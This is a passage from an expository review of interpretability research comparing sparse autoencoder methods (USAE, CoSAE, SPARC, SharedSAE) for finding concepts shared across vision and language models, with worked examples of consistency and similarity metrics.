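Overlap was higher for the 1,000 latents that co-fired most. Their average similarity to the separate SAEs' latents was 0.65 for DINOv2, 0.52 for the ViT and 0.40 for SigLIP. Thasarathan and colleagues infer that separate SAEs are more likely to find the most universal concepts. This fits poorly with the idea that joint training reveals new shared concepts, because the latents missing from the separate SAEs are more often those that co-fire less.

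Firing frequency could also explain the higher overlap. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment on GPT-2, latents that reappeared in nearly every run were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for those that almost never reappeared. *Position* also found that frequently active latents were more reproducible. Choosing the latents with the most co-fires favours those that fire often, so the chosen latents might overlap more with separate SAEs even if universality had no effect.

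Two latents with closely matching dictionary vectors may still affect the model's output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs also pass a test of their effect on the output. On DINOv2, a larger share passed at layer 11 than at layer 6. This is mildly encouraging for the USAE, which uses final-layer activations.

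The missing control is to train several ordinary SAEs on each vision model with different seeds, using the same dictionary size, sparsity and number of updates as the USAE. If the USAE matched these SAEs less well than those SAEs matched each other, joint training would have changed which features appear. Researchers could also train several USAEs to check whether the supposedly new concepts reappear.

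More stable SAEs would make such a test more precise. Fel and colleagues proposed the archetypal SAE for this purpose, which builds its dictionary vectors from weighted averages of real activations. A relaxed version raised the similarity between runs on DINOv2 from 0.54 to 0.93. But *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the gain to the runs' shared initialisation, not to the constraint on the dictionary vectors. If that is right, the high similarity is weak evidence that independent runs find the same concepts.

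## Does the same latent mean the same concept in every model?

A USAE could translate well between models and still use the same latent for different concepts in each. Translation only requires that SigLIP's dictionary can rebuild SigLIP's activation from DINOv2's code. Concept consistency requires both encoders to give every latent the same value for the same input. Dhimoila and colleagues, including USAE co-creator Thomas Fel, prove that the two properties are equivalent if each model reconstructs its own activations perfectly and no two codes decode to the same activation.

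An overcomplete dictionary breaks the second condition. Suppose a model's activations have two numbers and its dictionary has three vectors, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The code (1, 1, 0) decodes to (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), and the code (0, 0, 1) also decodes to (1, 1). If DINOv2's encoder produced the first code and SigLIP's produced the second, both codes would reconstruct this activation perfectly but share no active latents.

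Sparsity helps because it limits which codes the encoders can produce. With K = 1, the code (1, 1, 0) is impossible and the ambiguity disappears. But Dhimoila and colleagues describe how another ambiguity could arise during training. Suppose the autoencoders for DINOv2 and SigLIP each find the same strong feature early on, one at latent 40 and the other at latent 913. To decode SigLIP's codes, DINOv2's dictionary learns a copy of the feature at latent 913, and SigLIP's dictionary learns a copy at latent 40. Reconstruction and translation then both work with a single active latent, so the loss no longer pushes either encoder to switch to the other's latent.

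Such copying requires each dictionary to learn from the other model's codes. The USAE's published pseudocode updates a dictionary only when its own model's encoder is in use, which would prevent the copying unless gradients accumulate between steps. Translation doesn't guarantee that a latent means the same concept in every model, and only a test can show how consistent a trained USAE is.

### Testing translation and consistency separately

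Dhimoila and colleagues tested whether latents keep their meaning across DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised ViT. They trained a classifier to recognise ImageNet categories from a few latents in one model's code, then applied it unchanged to another model's code. For example, if latent 40 helps to identify dogs in DINOv2's code, it should do the same in SigLIP's. They also switched off selected latents in one model and checked whether switching off the same latents in another removed the same information. Their consistency score averages the results of these tests.

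| Training objective or method | Translation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Own reconstruction only | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Reconstruction and translation | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Reconstruction and consistency | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| All three | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| USAE | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| CoSAE | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Training for translation improved consistency only slightly, and training for consistency did not improve translation. In theory, identical codes should translate perfectly, but the proof requires exact equality and perfect reconstruction, which trained autoencoders don't achieve.

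The USAE's latents are partly consistent across models, scoring 0.44. This is twice the score of the autoencoder that the researchers trained for reconstruction and translation. The USAE's unusual update rule might explain the difference, but the researchers did not test this.

Their proposed improvement, the Coupled SAE (CoSAE), keeps a separate encoder and dictionary for each model and penalizes the squared difference between the models' codes for the same image. It applies this penalty and the translation loss to only 1% of the training data. For the rest, it matches the overall distributions of codes and reconstructions, which doesn't require knowing which activations come from the same image.

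The CoSAE translates as well as the USAE and is much more consistent. This suggests that the USAE's inconsistency did not come mainly from differences between the vision models, since changing the training objective removed so much of it without making translation worse. More paired data doesn't fully explain the improvement, because the version that applied both losses to every pair scored only 0.62.

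The experiment used one vector per image, whereas the original USAE used patch tokens. It therefore provides little evidence about concepts that occupy a small part of an image, such as jaws or the edges of objects.

Dhimoila and colleagues also checked their score against human judgement. Eight volunteers, all colleagues or relatives, saw the images that most strongly activated a latent in one model and chose which of two sets of images from another model matched. One set came from the latent with the same number and the other from a random latent.

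With separately trained SAEs, the volunteers chose the same-numbered latent 51.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They chose it 58.6% of the time for CoSAE latents whose classifiers failed to transfer between models, and 66.5% of the time for those whose classifiers transferred well. The score therefore reflects a similarity people can see. But a person would get about 66.5% by recognising the match in a third of the trials and guessing in the rest, so even the best-aligned latents often looked different.

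Two experiments on synthetic data seem to contradict each other. In one, training for translation produced almost perfect translation but a consistency score of zero. In the other, it raised the share of common features that both models represented at the same latent from 2.5% to 97.5%.

Dictionary size may explain this. The first experiment used 3,072 latents for activations of 384 numbers, which meant that many different codes could decode to the same activation. The second used at most 64 latents for activations of 64 numbers, which makes this unlikely. The USAE, with 6,144 latents for activations of at most 768 numbers, is much closer to the first experiment.

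### Forcing the models to use the same latents

In *SPARC*, Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) introduced a stricter method of the same name, which makes every model use the same active latents for a given input. They tested it on DINOv2 and on the image and text encoders of CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions.

SPARC's Global TopK rule adds up the models' scores for each latent and keeps the K latents with the highest totals, as a crosscoder with TopK does, but each model has its own values for those latents. In the earlier toy example, both models would use latent 2, with the codes (0, 0.5, 0) and (0, 1.9, 0). SPARC also uses a cross-reconstruction loss, which trains each model's code to rebuild the other models' activations.

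To test whether a latent means the same thing in two models, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues took the 50 test images that activated it most strongly in each model and counted their labels. They compared the counts a and b with a generalised Jaccard similarity:

J = Σ min(a, b) / Σ max(a, b)

The sums run over all labels. If the images for one model show 40 cats and 10 dogs, and those for the other show 30 cats and 20 dogs, the similarity is (30 + 10) / (40 + 20), or 0.67.

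SPARC averaged 0.80 on this measure and the USAE 0.22. The researchers also trained versions of SPARC without one or both of its components:

| How the models choose latents | Without cross-reconstruction loss | With cross-reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Jointly (Global TopK) | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from choosing latents jointly. Even with no loss to make the codes transferable, Global TopK scores 0.73.

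Part of that agreement follows from the Global TopK rule. Suppose the rule selects a latent for exactly 50 test images, and every model gives it a positive value on each. Those 50 images are then the top 50 for every model, so the similarity is 1 whatever the models represent. If the rule selects the latent for more than 50 images, the models' top 50 can differ, but they still all come from the selected images.

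Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also report that 84% of SPARC's latents were active in all three encoders, compared with 45% of the USAE's. This is weak evidence of shared meaning, because the version with neither component, which amounts to three separate SAEs, had 86% of its latents active in all three but a label agreement of only 0.17.

The USAE may not have had a fair test here. It captured only 11% of the variance in DINOv2's activations from DINOv2's own code, compared with 77% in the original study. A dictionary that barely reconstructs a model's activations is unlikely to contain good features for that model. SPARC with separate selection and the cross-reconstruction loss had the same problem, capturing only 7%. The retest also used a larger DINOv2, whole-image vectors, different training images and a text encoder. The retest shows that the USAE doesn't transfer easily to a new setting,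 but 0.22 is a poor estimate of agreement in the original setting.

### Letting each model choose alone

A better test of joint selection is to train with it and then let each model choose its own latents. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did this with four language models with one to two billion parameters each (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3). Its method also adds up scores, but normalises them first so that the model with the largest activations doesn't dominate. In half the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the latents for all four.

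Separate SAEs explained 83% of the variance in the models' activations on average, SharedSAE explained 80% with latents selected separately for each model, and the USAE explained 76%. SPARC fell from 73% with joint selection to 61% without it, mostly because its reconstruction of Gemma collapsed.

Ognev and colleagues had to reimplement the USAE, and their version translated between four language models much better than the original did between vision models. On average, one model's code explained 64% of the variance in another's activations, compared with 33% in the original study. These models have similar architectures and the same basic training task, so they may have more in common than DINOv2, SigLIP and the ViT.

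The researchers then measured the correlation of each latent's values between models on matching pieces of text. With joint selection, the median correlation was 0.94 for SPARC and 0.90 for SharedSAE. When latents were selected separately for each model, SPARC's median fell to zero and SharedSAE's to 0.79.

Joint selection can produce a high correlation by itself, because the calculation includes the tokens where the latent is zero. Suppose a latent is active on the same 1% of tokens in two models, and its active values vary independently, with a standard deviation half as large as their mean. The correlation is still about 0.8, because the latent is active and inactive on the same tokens in both models. SPARC's lead under joint selection is therefore weak evidence that the models represent the same concepts.

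SPARC's median correlation of zero overstates how much the models differ. Gemma used only about a quarter of SPARC's latents, and on these its correlation with each of the other models was around 0.75. The median is zero because the other three models also used many thousands of rare latents, on which they did not agree.

The USAE's median correlation was also zero, compared with the 0.43 that Ognev and colleagues obtained by pairing each latent in a separate SAE with its best match in another model's SAE. But the USAE did much better on latents that fire often. For a typical one, 28 of the 50 tokens that activated it most strongly were the same in two models, compared with 31.5 for SharedSAE and 13.5 for the matched separate SAEs. This suggests that a USAE aligns latents that fire often reasonably well and rare ones poorly, which fits the original study's finding that co-firing was concentrated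 in a minority of latents.

These tests used a USAE trained for half as long as the one that explained 76% of the variance. A version trained for a quarter as long as the tested one had a typical overlap of zero, so longer training might also improve the rare latents.

Matching activity doesn't establish that a latent does the same thing in each model. Ognev and colleagues found that written descriptions of SharedSAE's latents often carried over from one model to another, although most of the latents they sampled had no clear description in any model. A single description written for all four models was clear in at least one of them for 17% of the latents, compared with 30% when descriptions were written separately from each model's own examples. Scores for a latent's effect on the output had a correlation of only 0.48 between models. They conclude that the latents' functions are partly aligned,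 a weaker claim than saying the latents respond to similar text.

### The bias towards shared features

Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge a pressure towards shared concepts, which can keep out features that matter more to a single model. Suppose DINOv2's encoder has room for one more latent. One candidate would reduce the error for each of the three models by 2, and another would reduce DINOv2's error by 5 and leave the others unchanged. Training an ordinary SAE on DINOv2 would favor the second. Training a USAE would favor the first, because it reduces the total error by 6 rather than 5.

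This favours features that are useful to several models, but it doesn't make the models use the same latent for them. Crosscoders with TopK favour shared latents more strongly, as Dhimoila and colleagues explain, drawing on an earlier study by Minder and colleagues. A crosscoder has one limit on active latents for all models together, so representing a shared feature with two latents uses up two places. A USAE applies the limit to each encoder separately, so DINOv2 can use latent 40 and SigLIP latent 913 for the same feature without either encoder using an extra place.

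The bias doesn't necessarily create false matches. Dhimoila and colleagues generated data for two artificial models with no features in common and trained autoencoders to translate between them. In five runs, their statistical test found no shared latents, and the autoencoders recovered all the private features. When a quarter of each model's features were shared, the autoencoders still recovered 99% of the private ones, though the variance explained fell from 99% to 85%.

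These autoencoders had enough latents for every feature, shared or private. Real vision models may have far more features than a dictionary has latents, and shared features could then crowd out private ones. The synthetic result therefore doesn't rule out a serious bias in the USAE.

SharedSAE shows how hard it is to tell such a bias from real similarity. In a sample of 20,000 tokens, 1,397 of its 32,768 latents appeared to belong to a single model. With 100,000 tokens, only 305 of those 1,397 still did, 497 turned out to be shared, and nearly all the rest fired too rarely to classify.

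Ognev and colleagues then used the encoders' scores before TopK to examine the 66 model-specific latents that showed little or no correlation with other models. Only 24 had essentially no response in the other models. Either the language models have very few features unique to one model, or joint training limited how many such features the latents could represent.

Reconstruction quality favours the first explanation, since separate SAEs, which don't have to share latents across models, explained only three percentage points more variance than the USAE. But a private feature can account for very little variance and still matter to a model's output. The same checks would help with the USAE's DINOv2-specific latents for perspective and depth, some of which might have weak counterparts in SigLIP or the ViT.

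### Evidence from outside shared dictionaries

Comparisons that don't train a shared dictionary avoid this bias. The best-known support for universality comes from work on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which compares the distances between inputs inside different models. Critics dispute both the measurements and what they imply. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) cites recent studies which found that a model's width and depth can inflate similarity scores, and that the remaining similarity is mainly agreement about which inputs are close neighbours. Other studies have found that models can behave alike with very different representations, and that images and text align only when they carry enough of the same information. Ognev and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Koepke and colleagues as contesting how far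 models converge.

The criticism about width and depth narrows the hypothesis more than it refutes it. Huh and colleagues had themselves compared neighbourhoods, and agreement about neighbours is still a notable similarity between models trained in different ways. But it is a weaker similarity than sharing concepts, because two models could both place photographs of dogs close together while relying on different features.

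Mahner and colleagues looked for the shared features themselves in 162 vision models, using 22,248 photographs of objects. For each model, they calculated the similarity S between every pair of images from the activations in its second-to-last layer. They then approximated the table of similarities as

S ≈ WWᵀ

Here W has one row per image, 50 columns called dimensions, and no negative entries. Each dimension gives every image a weight, so one might have high weights for animals and another for red objects. Since all the models processed the same images, the researchers could match dimensions directly, without aligning the models' axes or training the models to agree.

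A dimension's universality score is its average squared cosine similarity to its matches in the other 161 models, corrected for chance. Scores ranged from almost zero to 0.54. Repeated runs on the same model typically agreed at 0.84, so the most universal dimensions reached about 64% of the practical maximum. Most models had both highly universal and highly specific dimensions. Untrained networks scored close to zero, so the agreement comes from training and not just from the images or the method.

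The universal dimensions were also easier for people to understand. Human raters found no clear pattern in 4% of the most universal dimensions, compared with 78% of the least universal. The most universal dimensions mostly represented kinds of object or other meaningful categories. Architecture, training objective, training data, model size and performance did not explain which dimensions were universal. Models with more universal dimensions better predicted human similarity judgements and neural activity in a visual area of the macaque brain.

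These results, from far more models, support the USAE study's finding that differently trained vision models share recognisable concepts. The concepts are coarser, though. Fifty dimensions per model can capture categories such as animals or food, but probably not most of the fine detail that 6,144 latents might represent. Photographs of single objects are also poorly suited to revealing the perspective and depth features that seemed specific to DINOv2.

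Mahner and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between how universal a dimension was and how much it contributed to reconstructing its model's table of similarities. The dimensions that other models lacked, most of which people couldn't interpret, contributed as much as the shared ones. The study therefore doesn't support the claim that the most important concepts are the most universal.
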